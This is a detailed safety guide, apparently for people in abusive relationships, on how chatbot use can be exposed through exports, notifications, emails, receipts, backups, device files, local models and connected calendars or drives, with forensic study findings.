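Copilot's export is the quickest. Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* describes a file that downloads straight to the device and contains what the person typed and what Copilot replied. It opens as a spreadsheet. Portable AI Memory's *Microsoft / Copilot*, a guide for software developers, lists four columns from a real export, for the conversation, time, author and message. Microsoft doesn't mention emailing the account's owner about the export. It may still do so, but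 she can't count on it.

### What she would notice

If a partner reads her chats on a device that is already signed in, she has almost nothing to notice. A new sign-in may trigger a code or an alert. An export from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini should trigger at least one message, so it is riskier for a partner who wants to stay hidden.

That protection can fail if the old family laptop still opens her email, because her husband can delete the notice before she sees it. With ChatGPT, he would have to watch the inbox for up to a week. Google's *Review security-related activity* explains that the account's list of security-related activity also includes data download requests made in the past 28 days, so she can check there even if the email is gone.

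None of these sources shows how often abusive partners export chatbot data. Exporting takes no technical skill, but a partner who can pick up a signed-in tablet every evening has little reason to request an export and wait for it. An export is more useful to a partner who is about to lose access, or who wants something to show relatives or a court.

She might also request an export herself before she deletes conversations from her account, since they may describe incidents with dates and she may want to keep that record. The notice goes to the same inbox, so her husband could learn from it that she is collecting something.

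### An archive in a shared folder

The downloaded file can be a bigger problem than the notice. She has to be signed in to use the download link, but anyone who can use the computer can ordinarily open the file. It usually ends up in the Downloads folder, and unpacking it creates a second copy in a folder beside the compressed one.

If the computer copies its folders to a cloud service, the archive may soon be on other devices too. Google warns people who send a Takeout archive to an outside storage service not to share the folder with anyone else. Someone could easily forget that a folder is shared, such as one the couple once set up for holiday photos.

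Once her husband has an exported copy, the file will still contain the conversations as they were on the day of the export, even if she changes her password, signs out every device and deletes every chat. ChatGPT's viewer opens the file on the computer without uploading anything, so her account wouldn't show that he had opened it.

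## What do notifications, emails, receipts and family-account reports show?

An abusive partner has to open an app or folder to find a chat title or an exported file. But a notification can appear on a screen while the partner is nearby, and receipts and usage reports may go straight to an account the partner manages.

### From the service to the lock screen

A push notification is a short message that a company sends to an app on someone's device, even when the app is closed. If the woman asks ChatGPT to research custody rules and puts her phone down while it works, OpenAI can send an alert to her phone when the report is ready.

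The alert goes through Apple or Google before it reaches the device. On an iPhone, the app obtains a code that identifies the device, and the chatbot company links that code to the user's account. Apple's *Setting up a remote notification server* explains that the company then sends the alert and the code to Apple's notification service, which delivers the alert to the device. Google's *FCM Architectural Overview* describes a similar route for Android.

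Switching the phone off may only delay the alert, because Apple can store it and deliver it when the phone is back online. An alert about a report she requested at lunchtime could therefore appear at dinner. The shared tablet may also get the alert if its ChatGPT app is signed in to her account and allowed to send notifications.

EFF, a US digital rights organisation, warned in April 2026 that Apple and Google may be able to read the text of an alert unless the app's maker hides it from them. They also collect some information about which app sent an alert and when. An abusive partner can't look up these records, and EFF notes that even the police need a judge's order to get them. In a shared home, alerts shown on the screen are therefore a much bigger risk.

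### What the chatbots send

Dave's Computer Tips, a small technology blog, lists five kinds of ChatGPT notification. The last column of the table is an estimate, because the exact wording can vary.

| Notification | When ChatGPT sends it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Response | A slow request, such as research or an image, is ready | Use of ChatGPT, and perhaps the title or part of the answer |
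| Tasks | A task she created has an update | The subject, and perhaps part of the result |
| Group chat | Someone writes in a group conversation | Perhaps a name and part of the message |
| Projects | Someone invites her by email to a shared project | Perhaps the name of the project or the other person |
| Recommendations | OpenAI promotes a tool or feature | Only that she uses ChatGPT |

Tasks need the most care because they keep sending alerts after the conversation is over. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes tasks that run at set times and others that watch for a change. A woman who is thinking of leaving her husband might ask ChatGPT to tell her when a two-bedroom flat becomes available near her sister's home. An alert three weeks later could reveal the plan to him even if he has never seen the chat.

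She can choose to receive task alerts as push notifications, emails or both, but she can set an exact time for a task only if she has a paid account. On a free account, tasks run in broad periods such as "morning" or "night", so she can't make sure that an alert arrives while her partner is at work.

OpenAI says ChatGPT may also create a task she didn't ask for, a weekly finances update, if she connects a bank account to its finance feature. This could cause trouble for a woman whose husband checks what she spends, especially if he doesn't know about the account. She can pause or delete the update without turning off her other notifications.

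Until recently, some users also received unprompted daily updates from a feature called Pulse. OpenAI is withdrawing it and suggests a scheduled daily briefing instead, which can draw on past chats and emails. Such a briefing could mention a question about custody that the user asked the week before.

The Claude and Gemini apps can also alert people when a long task is finished, and Gemini can run scheduled requests. It is less clear how much text these alerts show, or what Copilot sends. With any of the four services, it is safer to assume that an alert may show the conversation title or the first words of the answer.

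One ChatGPT alert goes to someone other than the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May an optional feature that lets an adult name one person whom OpenAI may alert, but only about conversations concerning suicide. Automated systems look for signs of serious danger, and trained reviewers then decide whether to notify the contact by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

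A trusted contact who receives an alert from ChatGPT learns that the user discussed suicide in a worrying way but doesn't see any of the chat, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT tells the user beforehand that it may send the alert.

The alert works well if the contact is a good friend. But a woman may have named her husband when things were better between them, and he could use the alert to argue that she is unstable or unfit to look after the children. The feature does nothing until a contact accepts the invitation. She can check whom the account lists in ChatGPT's settings, which is worth doing if he has ever had the account open.

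### How much the lock screen shows

iPhones with Face ID hide the text of notifications by default until the phone is unlocked, according to MacRumors' *How to Disable Lock Screen Notification Previews on iPhone and iPad*. If her phone lights up on the kitchen table, her husband sees that ChatGPT has sent something but not what it says. The text appears when the phone recognises her face, which may happen while he is sitting next to her.

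MacRumors mentions this default only for phones with Face ID, so the setting is worth checking on older models. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, she can show previews always, only when the phone is unlocked, or never, either for the whole phone or for a single app.

Android phones usually reveal more. Android Authority's *Android 16 automatically hides some sensitive notifications from the lock screen* (2024) reports that they show all notification content on the lock screen by default. Menus and defaults can differ between manufacturers, but most phones have a setting that hides sensitive content. Even with that setting on, the lock screen may show which app sent the alert.

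Android 16 hides one-time sign-in codes on the lock screen in higher-risk situations. Google's example is a phone that isn't connected to Wi-Fi and hasn't been unlocked recently.

This should help if a stranger steals the phone, but it helps much less against a husband, because at home her phone is normally on the Wi-Fi. If a code for her ChatGPT account arrives by email or text message, he may be able to read it without touching the phone, and could then use it to get into her account.

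### Other screens and old alerts

Notifications often appear on more than one screen. A smartwatch typically repeats alerts from the phone, so someone nearby may be able to read them on the wearer's wrist. An iPhone charging on its side, such as on a bedside table, can also show notifications in StandBy mode.

Phone notifications can also appear on a computer, which is easy to forget. A Mac can show notifications from an iPhone that uses the same Apple account, and Microsoft's Phone Link app can show an Android phone's notifications on a Windows computer. These connections normally stay in place until someone removes them. If a woman connected her phone to the family laptop two years ago to copy photos, an alert about her custody research may appear there while her husband is using it.

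ChatGPT's website can send notifications to a computer once the user allows them in the browser, and people tend to click "Allow" without much thought. If someone does this on a shared laptop, hiding previews on their phone won't affect the laptop's alerts.

iPhones allow notifications by default while the screen is being shared or mirrored on a television, so anyone watching could see a chatbot's alert. Cars are less likely to show a chatbot's own alerts because they mostly handle calls and messages. But Apple's CarPlay can announce incoming text messages, and OpenAI sends some of its messages by text.

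Alerts can also stay readable after the screen goes dark. Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad* describes Notification Centre, which opens with a swipe from the lock screen, as a scrollable history. The preview setting still controls whether the text is visible there, and the owner can clear the list.

On Android, swiping an alert away may not remove every copy. Many phones, but not all, have a notification history that shows recently dismissed alerts and those from the last 24 hours, according to Google's *Control notifications on Android*. On these phones, an abusive partner who knows the passcode could read an alert that the user dismissed earlier that day.

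Forensic tools have sometimes recovered older notifications. 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages* describes a case in which the FBI recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone. The phone had kept copies in its notification storage even after the app was deleted. The same could have happened with chatbot notifications.

Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2* (2026) confirms that phones could keep notifications marked for deletion. Apple released a fix on 22 April 2026, and 404 Media reports that the update also removes copies that a phone had already saved. An iPhone without the update may still have them, but recovering them takes technical access that very few partners have.

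### What the inbox gives away

Anyone who reads her email can learn a good deal about her chatbot use without opening the chatbot.

| Email | What it usually contains | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome or marketing message | The name of the service and its features | That she has an account |
| Sign-in code or link | A code or link that works for a short time | That someone is trying to sign in, and possibly how to get in |
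| New-device or security alert | Often the device, time and approximate location | That she has another device, or where she is |
| Export notice | A download link | That someone has asked for a copy of the account's data |
| Task update | The name of the task, and perhaps its result | What she has asked the chatbot to do |
| Receipt | The plan, price and date | That she pays for the service |

The marketing emails are harmless for most people, because many of their coworkers may get the same ones. They matter more to a woman who has told her husband that she doesn't use chatbots.

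A task update is more likely to reveal what the chat was about. If she gets task alerts by email, the inbox may receive a message about each new flat near her sister. Deleting a task's chat pauses the task, according to OpenAI, but emails that have already arrived stay in the inbox.

An email can also trigger its own notification. Apple says that previews can include text from Mail, so the first line of a task update could appear on the lock screen even if she has turned off ChatGPT notifications. The family laptop may also show the email if it still has access to her inbox.

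A search of her email for "OpenAI" or "Claude" normally brings up messages from years ago, and deleted emails often stay in the trash folder for weeks. If she set up automatic forwarding to a joint household address, her husband may have copies that she can't delete.

### Why the inbox can open the chatbot account

When someone forgets a password, most services send a link or code to the email address on the account. Whoever receives it can choose a new password without knowing the old one, because the service in effect treats control of the inbox as proof of identity.

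A husband who can open his wife's email may be able to reset her ChatGPT password without knowing the current one, so even a long, unusual password doesn't help much against him.

He would find it hard to hide this from her for long, because her password would stop working and her phone would probably sign her out of ChatGPT. She might take that for a technical fault, especially if he deleted the reset email before she saw it.

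OpenAI says some ChatGPT accounts have only a phone number. For those accounts, it matters more who can see the messages on the user's phone, or on a tablet that receives copies.

The email account has its own recovery options, usually a second email address or a phone number. Someone who set up her email ten years ago may have entered her husband's number because it was handy. If it is still there, he may be able to get into the email account and then the chatbot, even after she has changed both passwords. So she should check the recovery details before relying on a new password.

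### What payment records show

A free chatbot account leaves no payment record. Records for a paid account normally show the product, price and date but none of the conversation, because the payment processor has no reason to receive it. The layout and product name vary.

| Record | Who may see it | What it normally shows |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt from the chatbot company | Anyone who can open her email | Plan, price, date and part of the card number |
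| Receipt from Apple or Google | Anyone who can open her email, and often the person whose card pays | App or subscription, price and date |
| Purchase history in a family group | Sometimes other members of the group | Names of apps, possibly including free ones |
| Bank or card statement | Everyone with access to the bank account or card | Name of the seller, amount and date |

If she subscribes on ChatGPT's or Claude's website, the bank or card statement will probably name OpenAI or Anthropic. A subscription bought through an iPhone app usually appears as a general charge from Apple, which could also be for music or storage. Google's charges are often more specific and may include the app's name.

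Paid versions of Gemini and Copilot can be part of a larger Google or Microsoft package. The payment may then look like an ordinary household bill, and it doesn't prove that anyone has used the chatbot.

In a family group that shares purchases, the manager's card may pay for what the other adults buy, and the manager may get a receipt for each purchase. A husband who manages the group and sees only "Apple" on the card statement could therefore find "ChatGPT" on the receipt in his inbox. His wife can delete her copy of the receipt, but she can't remove the one in his inbox.

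Apple's family groups can also let members see one another's downloaded apps. Even a free chatbot app could show up there. People can usually hide an app from the shared list, but it can still be on the phone.

Cancelling a subscription doesn't remove earlier payments from the payment history, and it may trigger another email. If an abusive partner already knows about the subscription, cancelling it could also draw more attention than keeping it.

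### Family reports and parental controls

Phones record how long people use each app, through Screen Time on iPhones and Digital Wellbeing on many Android phones. A report on a woman's own phone might show that she used ChatGPT for 70 minutes on Tuesday, mostly after midnight. Screen Time can also list websites. These reports contain no chat text, but an abusive partner who sees a sudden run of late nights may start an argument over it.

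Apple and Google designed their remote reports for children's accounts, so the person who manages a family group doesn't normally receive another adult's report. But a husband who knows his wife's passcode can open the report on her phone. If the couple share one Apple account, usage from several devices may also appear together.

*Am I Being Tracked & Monitored?*, a guide connected with the safety-planning app myPlan, lists location, messages, call history and documents among the things an abusive partner could reach through family-sharing accounts. The list is useful for deciding what to check, but ordinary family membership doesn't give the manager access to all of this for another adult. Much of it would require a shared account, location sharing or access to the device.

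The guide also describes a more serious arrangement, in which an abuser gives his partner a phone as a present but keeps the account in his own name. He can then generally see information such as app downloads, device use and cloud storage. Even if she has changed the passcode, she may still be using his account. She should also ask for help if she is listed as a child in the family group, because a supervised account can give the group's manager reports and control over apps.

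Chatbots have parental controls too. ChatGPT's connect a teenager's account to a parent's, and let the parent change some settings and receive a safety alert in certain emergencies. They don't ordinarily let the parent read the chats. An adult's account shouldn't be under these controls.

Parental alerts could still affect a mother whose teenage daughter uses ChatGPT. If the girl writes that she can't bear what is happening at home, an alert about her distress might go to her father, because his account is the one connected to hers. This would be rare, but a family that shares devices should know which parent receives the alerts.

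### The home network and the phone bill

Before her phone can contact ChatGPT over the home Wi-Fi, it has to use the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up the numerical address for chatgpt.com. The home router often handles this request and may record the site's name, the time and the device.

If her husband manages the router or the internet account, he may be able to open that record in an app. Some routers keep no useful history, while others list the websites visited as part of their parental controls. The guide *Am I Being Tracked & Monitored?* warns that someone with access to the home internet account could see which websites a person visits.

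An entry such as "chatgpt.com, 23.40, her phone" shows that the phone contacted the service, but not what she asked. The time may not be when she used it, because apps sometimes contact their servers in the background. Entries for Google and Microsoft are even less informative, since phones and computers contact those companies for many reasons. A husband looking for proof may not care about these distinctions.

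Some browsers and phones encrypt the DNS request, which can keep the website's name out of a simple router log, but other parts of the connection may still reveal it. A virtual private network (VPN) sends the traffic through another company's server and usually hides the websites from the router. The same guide suggests a VPN as one option. However, the router may show the connection to the VPN, and the VPN app has its own icon, so a VPN could prompt questions in a home where nobody has used one before.

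When she uses mobile data, the request goes through the phone company's network rather than the home router. An ordinary bill shows how much data she used but not which websites she visited or what she typed. The phone company may offer parental controls that report more if someone has turned them on for her number.

Whoever manages a shared phone plan may be able to see the numbers and times of calls and text messages. This could include a text that delivered a sign-in code, though the record wouldn't show the code itself.

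If the chatbot gives her a solicitor's number and she calls it, the phone bill may also list that call, with its date and length. Some countries keep calls to certain abuse helplines off the bill, but this doesn't cover every number a chatbot might suggest.

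## What remains in backups and in files on the device?

If the woman deletes the ChatGPT app because she worries about what her husband might find, she also deletes the files it stored on her phone. But the conversation stays in her ChatGPT account, and last night's backup of the phone may contain another copy.

The provider keeps a copy of the chats on its servers, and anyone signed in to the account can open it. The app keeps another copy in files on the phone or computer so old chats open quickly. A backup copies much of the device, often including those files, so the owner can set up a replacement if the device breaks or goes missing.

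Deleting one copy of a chat doesn't reliably delete the others. Deleting it in the app removes it from her account's history, but the company may keep it on its servers for a while, and a backup made the day before doesn't change.

Conversation files are easier to get to on a computer than on a phone. An iPhone or an ordinary Android phone keeps each app's files in an area that no normal menu opens, so reading them there takes technical access. On a computer, someone who signs in to the same Windows or Mac account can look through most of its folders, and some chatbot programs have stored conversations there as plain text.

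### What a phone backup contains

According to Apple's *What does iCloud back up?*, iCloud Backup periodically saves a copy of whatever on an iPhone doesn't already sync to iCloud. An older help page, Ferris State University's *iCloud & iTunes*, lists app data, photos, text messages, device settings and Home screen layout as part of the backup. A backup can therefore include what a chatbot app has stored on the phone, unless the app's maker has excluded it.

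Android works in a similar way. Google's *Back up user data with Auto Backup* explains that Android automatically uploads up to 25 MB of data for each app to the user's Google Drive, enough for about four million words of plain English text.

App makers can opt out of backups, and Google advises them to exclude particularly sensitive data or require stronger encryption for it. A conversation about leaving an abusive partner is surely sensitive, but the makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot don't seem to have said publicly whether their phone apps exclude chats, so it is safer to assume that a backup contains them.

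A backup can also reveal that she uses a chatbot. The iCloud storage settings usually list the apps in a phone's backup. Someone with her unlocked phone could find ChatGPT there even if she has moved its icon off the Home screen.

She may be able to leave one app out of the backup. Android Authority found switches that turn off Android's backup for individual apps, with a message that Google will also delete its existing copy. iPhones have similar switches for iCloud Backup. Turning off backup for one app attracts less attention than turning it off entirely, and her photos and messages stay backed up.

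### What the encryption covers

Apple encrypts iCloud backups, but by default it keeps the keys in its own data centres, according to Apple's *iCloud data security overview*. So Apple can help a customer who has forgotten a password, and it can open a backup if a court orders it to.

People can turn on a stronger setting, Advanced Data Protection, which leaves the encryption keys only on their trusted devices. Apple says this raises the number of data categories with end-to-end encryption from 14 to 23, with backups, photos and notes among the additions. End-to-end encryption means the company storing the data can't read it.

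On phones with Android 9 or later, the screen lock helps protect the backup in a similar way. If the owner has set a PIN, pattern or password, Google encrypts the backup with a key that Google doesn't know, and the screen lock protects that key.

These measures work well against a thief or someone who breaks into a company's servers, but much less well against a husband who knows his wife's passcode. On Android, the passcode protects the backup's key. On an iPhone with Advanced Data Protection, he can use the passcode to unlock her phone, which is a trusted device.

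### What comes back on another phone

To restore her backup to another phone, her husband would normally need the password for her Apple or Google account and a verification code. On Android, he would usually also need her old phone's PIN. So he would need access to her account, and often to her phone as well, because the code tends to arrive on a phone she already uses.

The new phone would then show much of what was on the old one, including her text messages, her photos and the chatbot's icon. Her chats might not open straight away. In a thread on Apple's user forum, *Does iCloud backup data from apps that are not designed to sync*, another user told azhar238 (2021) that app makers often exclude sign-in tokens from backups, so people have to log in to those apps again. That answer isn't a statement by Apple and isn't specific to chatbots.

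If ChatGPT's app works this way, he would reach a sign-in page. If he could sign in, he wouldn't need the backup, because the app would load her conversations from OpenAI's servers. A backup could matter more for a chat she has since deleted from her account. But even if restoring the app brought back the old file, the app might remove it when it next refreshed its history, so he would probably need technical access to read it.

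A family member could also restore a backup without meaning any harm. When a tablet breaks, someone may set up its replacement from the last backup to get the children's games back quickly. If the old tablet used the woman's account, the new one may use it too, and the backup may restore her photos and the chatbot app along with the games.

Phones can also back up to a computer. Many people used to connect an iPhone to the family computer by cable, and any backup made that way stays there until somebody deletes it. The owner can protect it with a password, but Apple doesn't require one. Reading a backup that has no password still takes special software, so it counts as technical access, but it can be done without the phone. The woman may not remember a backup the computer made in 2022, but it would be too old to contain most of her chats.

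The computer's backups may be a bigger problem, because they are easier to open. Time Machine on a Mac, for instance, keeps earlier versions of files for as long as the backup disk has room. If a woman exported her ChatGPT history last month and then deleted it from the Downloads folder, the archive may still be on that disk. Her husband would need only access to her devices to find it.

### Screenshots, app previews and Windows Recall

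Someone might screenshot part of a conversation to show a friend the chatbot's advice or to keep a helpline number. The phone saves the screenshot in the photo library, where anyone who borrows the phone to look at holiday pictures may see it.

If iCloud Photos is on, a screenshot also appears on other devices that use iCloud Photos with the same Apple account. Google Photos can do much the same, although on Android it may back up screenshots only if the user has turned on backup for the screenshots folder.

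Couples often share photos deliberately as well. Apple's Shared Photo Library lets up to six people combine their pictures, and Google Photos can automatically share one person's photos with a partner. Whether this includes a screenshot depends on the settings the couple chose when they set up the sharing, perhaps years ago. If the screenshot is shared, an abusive partner can see it on their own phone without access to the other person's devices.

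Photo apps can recognise text in pictures, so a search for "custody" may bring up a screenshot of a chat about custody. A deleted screenshot normally stays in a "recently deleted" album or trash folder for about a month, or sometimes two months in Google Photos.

When someone switches apps, the phone also keeps an image of the app they left and shows it in the app switcher, the screen of recently used apps. A person with access to the phone may be able to read part of a chatbot's reply there without opening the chatbot. Some apps, especially banking apps, hide this image. A user can open the switcher to check what her chatbot shows, and she can swipe the app away when she has finished.

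Recall, a Windows feature on the newer computers that Microsoft sells as Copilot+ PCs, saves frequent snapshots of the screen so that users can search for something they saw earlier. If they read a ChatGPT reply while Recall is on, a snapshot may contain all the text on the screen, and deleting the chat doesn't delete the snapshot.

Microsoft delayed Recall in 2024 after security researchers criticised it. The version it released in 2025 stays off until somebody turns it on, encrypts the snapshots on the computer, and requires a Windows Hello sign-in to view them. Windows Hello accepts a PIN as well as a face or fingerprint, so a husband who knows his wife's PIN may be able to look through her snapshots.

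Recall keeps separate snapshots for each Windows account, so a couple who share an account also share whatever Recall has saved. Recall leaves out private windows in the main browsers, and the user can set it to ignore particular apps and websites. If she uses ChatGPT's Windows app instead of the website, she would have to exclude the app herself.

### What examiners have found on phones

Most of what outsiders know about a chatbot app's files comes from digital forensics, the recovery of evidence from devices. Researchers usually examine their own test phones, with full control and as much time as they need. Their results show what someone with technical access might recover, which is far more than a partner would see in five minutes with the phone.

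The 2023 Dakota State University test found no conversation text in two phones' browsers, but it did recover conversations from ChatGPT's iPhone app. The app test involved three conversations in the same account: one that the examiner kept, one that the examiner deleted, and one from another phone. Commercial extraction equipment recovered the titles and all the messages of the kept conversation from the test iPhone 8. It also recovered the whole conversation from the other phone, because the app had copied it over when it refreshed its history.

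So a device can contain the text of a chat written on another device. If the ChatGPT app on the shared tablet is signed in to the woman's account, the chats she had on her phone may be in the tablet's files as well as on its screen.

The examiner didn't find the deleted conversation. After the examiner removed the app, the only trace left of the app was its name in a system record. But the phone's software was too new for the most thorough kind of extraction, so the deleted chat may have left traces that this test couldn't reach.

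Dragonas, Lambrinoudakis and Nakoutis published an academic study of ChatGPT's Android and iPhone apps in 2024. Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026) report in *Ex Machina* that the study found stored prompts and access tokens, among other traces. A token can be more revealing than a stored message, because a skilled person may be able to use it to fetch the provider's copy of the conversation.

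The research then widened to other services. *Conversational AI forensics* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for investigators to examine ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude. According to *LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025), that study found traces common to the four services that revealed what users did and intended. The method again assumes an investigator's technical access.

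The blog post *Forensic and Privacy Analysis of LLM Mobile Apps*, from International Forensic Scientist Awards, claims that ChatGPT and Copilot store conversations on the phone as plain text, while Gemini stores them in the cloud. But it gives no app versions or test method, so it is a poor basis for choosing which of the four apps to use.

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, write that even investigators often don't know which traces an AI system leaves, and lack established ways to analyse many of those they find. Apps also change with every update, so a test from 2023 or 2024 that found nothing is weak evidence about the version on someone's phone today.

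### Companion apps

Someone who feels isolated may confide in a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or romantic partner. Comeaux and colleagues examined six of these apps on a simulated Android phone. They had "rooted" the phone, which removes the restrictions that normally stop a person from reading apps' private files. On an ordinary phone, neither the owner nor her husband has this access.

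Four of the apps (Replika, Linky AI, Persona AI and Fantasy AI) stored conversations on the device in readable form. Persona AI and Fantasy AI were nearly the same app under two names, so they hardly count as separate examples. Replika also kept a list of facts it had collected about the user, from which someone could learn a good deal without reading the conversations.

The other two relied more on their servers. Character.AI stored no conversations on the device, and Kindroid kept its main record online. But both left sign-in data on the phone, which the researchers used to retrieve the conversations.

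Comeaux and colleagues then deleted what they could, and the four apps with local copies did badly.

| App | What the researchers deleted | What they could still recover |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | The whole account | Complete conversations, from error logs on the device |
| Linky AI | A conversation | The original conversation, which the app had only hidden |
| Persona AI and Fantasy AI | Conversations | The same conversations, from a temporary database file |
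| Character.AI | Single messages | Nothing, though the company may have its own backups |
| Kindroid | The whole account | No conversations |

In the four apps with local copies, a conversation could disappear from the screen while its text stayed on the phone. A partner who uses only ordinary menus would see that the conversation was gone. The leftover files matter more if someone with forensic tools might get the phone, for example during a court case.

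These results don't carry over directly to ChatGPT or Claude, which are different apps from different companies. The study didn't test iPhones either, but Comeaux and colleagues cite a 2025 examination by Hargreaves and Drury that found fragments of Replika conversations on iPhone. The problem probably isn't limited to Android.

### Chatbot apps on computers

In July 2024, the developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito showed that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations as unprotected plain text. Other programs on the Mac could read them, and so could anyone signed in to the same Mac account who knew where to look. This required much less access and knowledge than the phone studies assumed. OpenAI soon released an update that encrypted the stored chats.

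An up-to-date Mac app shouldn't have this fault. But if the woman was already using the app before the update, a computer backup from that time could still contain the old files.

An early version of ChatGPT's Windows app also left readable conversations in its files. In a blog post, the forensic examiner ogmini (2025) describes finding them by opening some of the files in a program that displays their raw contents. This required access to the Windows account and some technical skill, but no special equipment.

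In *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025) examined a single Windows 11 computer. They asked ChatGPT for a fake bank email, among other things, and copied the disk and the working memory, which holds whatever the computer is currently using. They then removed the app, copied the memory again, and still found text from the email.

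This depended on nobody having restarted the computer, because working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Traces in the Windows settings database remained after the computer was switched off, so an examiner could still tell that someone had used ChatGPT on it. The researchers gave themselves complete access to the computer and didn't test an encrypted disk.

Disk encryption helps if someone takes the computer and tries to read the disk without signing in. It doesn't protect the files from a partner who knows the Windows password, because signing in unlocks them.

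If she uses ChatGPT's website instead, the browser keeps some of the site's files on the computer. Dakota State University found no conversation text in the phone browsers it tested, but it didn't test computer browsers, where the result may be different.

Chatbots built into a browser may leave more behind because they are part of the program and can work with its open tabs. If the browser crashes, the file it uses to reopen those tabs may also include the contents of the chatbot's panel, so the conversation could reappear when someone next opens the browser.

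### Models that run on the computer itself

A person worried about these copies might avoid chatbot companies altogether by using a free program such as LM Studio, Jan or GPT4All, which can download a language model and run it on a home computer. The questions then don't have to be sent over the internet, so no provider has a copy, and once the model has downloaded, the home router has no chatbot traffic to record.

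The earlier messages in a conversation have to be kept somewhere, because the model receives them again at each turn. With ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers send them. With a local model, the program on the computer does this, and it usually saves the conversation there so the user can return to it later.

Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, entered ten prompts in each of three programs, on both Windows and Linux, to test what remained on the disk. LM Studio saved all ten prompts and their replies as readable text, with the times. Ollama, when used by typing commands, saved the prompts but not the replies. A more basic program, llama.cpp, left no prompts on the disk when Murtuza typed them into a running session.

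The easiest program to use therefore kept the most data. LM Studio can also keep text from documents that a user attaches to a chat. If the woman asks it to explain a solicitor's letter and then deletes the letter, parts of the text may remain in the program's files.

Murtuza worked from complete copies of unencrypted disks, which requires technical access. An abusive husband who shares his wife's computer may not need that access. LM Studio doesn't normally ask for a password, so anyone using the same Windows account can open it and read her past chats, as they could with ChatGPT if she had left it signed in. LM Studio also has no security page where she could end his access from another device.

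Jeong and colleagues created 100 chats in each of several such programs on Windows 11, deleted half through the program's own menus, and tried to recover the deleted chats from the files that remained. They did the same with attached files in the programs that accepted them.

| Program | Deleted chats | Deleted attachments |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbox | 29 of 50 recovered | All 50 recovered |
| Jan | Recovered from a detailed activity log | Not supported |
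| Msty | Generally not recoverable | Recovered |
| LM Studio | None recovered | None recovered |
| GPT4All | None recovered | None recovered |

Murtuza found that LM Studio kept the fullest record of chats that hadn't been deleted. Jeong and colleagues, who used an earlier version of the program, deleted their chats and found few traces in the remaining files. But Murtuza considers deleted chats highly recoverable from the disk's unused space, where old data can survive until the computer writes over it. Deleting a chat in LM Studio therefore probably hides it from someone browsing the folders, but perhaps not from a forensic examiner.

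Chatbox and some of the others can also connect to OpenAI's models over the internet, through a paid access key. The program then sends the questions to OpenAI but saves the chats on the computer, so they don't appear in the user's ChatGPT history. Someone who checked only her ChatGPT account would miss these chats, but could read them in full by opening Chatbox on the family laptop.

A separate Windows account with its own password keeps a casual user from opening these files. It protects her less if her husband set up the computer, since whoever has the administrator account can usually open everyone's folders. The program may also draw attention, because a single model often takes up several gigabytes and can appear near the top of the list when somebody checks why the disk is full.

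## What do connected apps, voice assistants, shared links and chatbot memory carry elsewhere?

A backup contains copies of what the woman typed. A chatbot can also use her words to create a calendar entry or a fact saved in its memory, and store it where she doesn't think to look. These traces often remain after she deletes the conversation.

### What a connected app can read and change

A connected app is another service, such as email or a calendar, that the user lets the chatbot read or change. If she connects Gmail and asks when the school trip is, ChatGPT searches her email and puts the answer in the chat. If she asks it to draft a reply to the school, the draft appears in her Gmail account.

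According to OpenAI's *Plugins and skills*, ChatGPT can check Google Calendar to see when someone is free and create events there. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes connections to Google Drive, Slack and, more recently, iCloud Mail and Calendar. Gemini can also create, move and cancel calendar events, according to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*.

If ChatGPT summarises a solicitor's email, the summary stays in the conversation, so someone who opens ChatGPT on a shared tablet can read it without access to the user's inbox. While Gmail is connected, that person may also be able to search the user's email through ChatGPT. Signing out of Gmail on the tablet therefore isn't enough to keep the emails private if ChatGPT is still signed in there.

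Some information also goes from the chat to the connected app. OpenAI says an app handling a request may receive relevant details from her conversations and from ChatGPT's memory, as well as her approximate location. If she looks for a flat through a property app, the app's company might learn that she needs room for two children. The company's own privacy policy then covers that information.

### How a reminder reaches the family calendar

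Suppose she has connected Google Calendar to ChatGPT and asks ChatGPT to remind her about an appointment with a solicitor on Thursday at two. ChatGPT might schedule its own reminder, or it might create a calendar event with a title such as "Solicitor appointment".

Who can see the event depends on which calendar it goes into. When someone creates a family group, Google automatically creates a calendar called "Family". Every member can see and edit it on any device where they are signed in, and her husband manages the group.

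The event would normally go into her main calendar. It could end up in "Family" if she has asked ChatGPT to put the children's dentist appointments there, or if she picks the wrong calendar herself. If she shared her main calendar with her husband years ago, he could see the event there too.

Google doesn't notify family members when someone adds, changes or deletes an event in the family calendar. But by default they get reminders for its upcoming events, just as they do for their own. If her husband doesn't open the calendar that week, he may first learn about the solicitor from a reminder on his phone on Thursday, when she is already on her way.

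If she notices the event on Tuesday, she can delete it without sending him an alert. But he may already have seen it, and Google Calendar usually keeps deleted events in a bin for about 30 days, where other people who can edit the calendar may find them. Deleting the conversation in ChatGPT doesn't remove the event.

OpenAI says ChatGPT can create, edit, move and share files in a connected Google Drive. If a woman asks it to add last night's argument to a diary in a folder she shares with her husband, he can read it. Google Docs also keeps earlier versions of a document, so the entry may remain in the version history after she deletes it.

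### Permissions and logs

She may be able to stop ChatGPT before it creates the calendar event. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, though not every account or app offers all of them.

| Setting | Does ChatGPT ask before it reads? | Does it ask before it changes something? |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Yes | Yes |
| Allow read actions | No | Yes |
| Allow low-risk actions | Not if the action counts as low-risk | Only for higher-risk actions, some of which it may refuse |
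| Allow all actions | No | No |

When ChatGPT asks for approval, it shows a card with the app and the proposed action. With either of the first two settings, she can check the card before anything reaches the calendar. With the third, she may not see a card first, because it isn't clear whether a new calendar event counts as low-risk.

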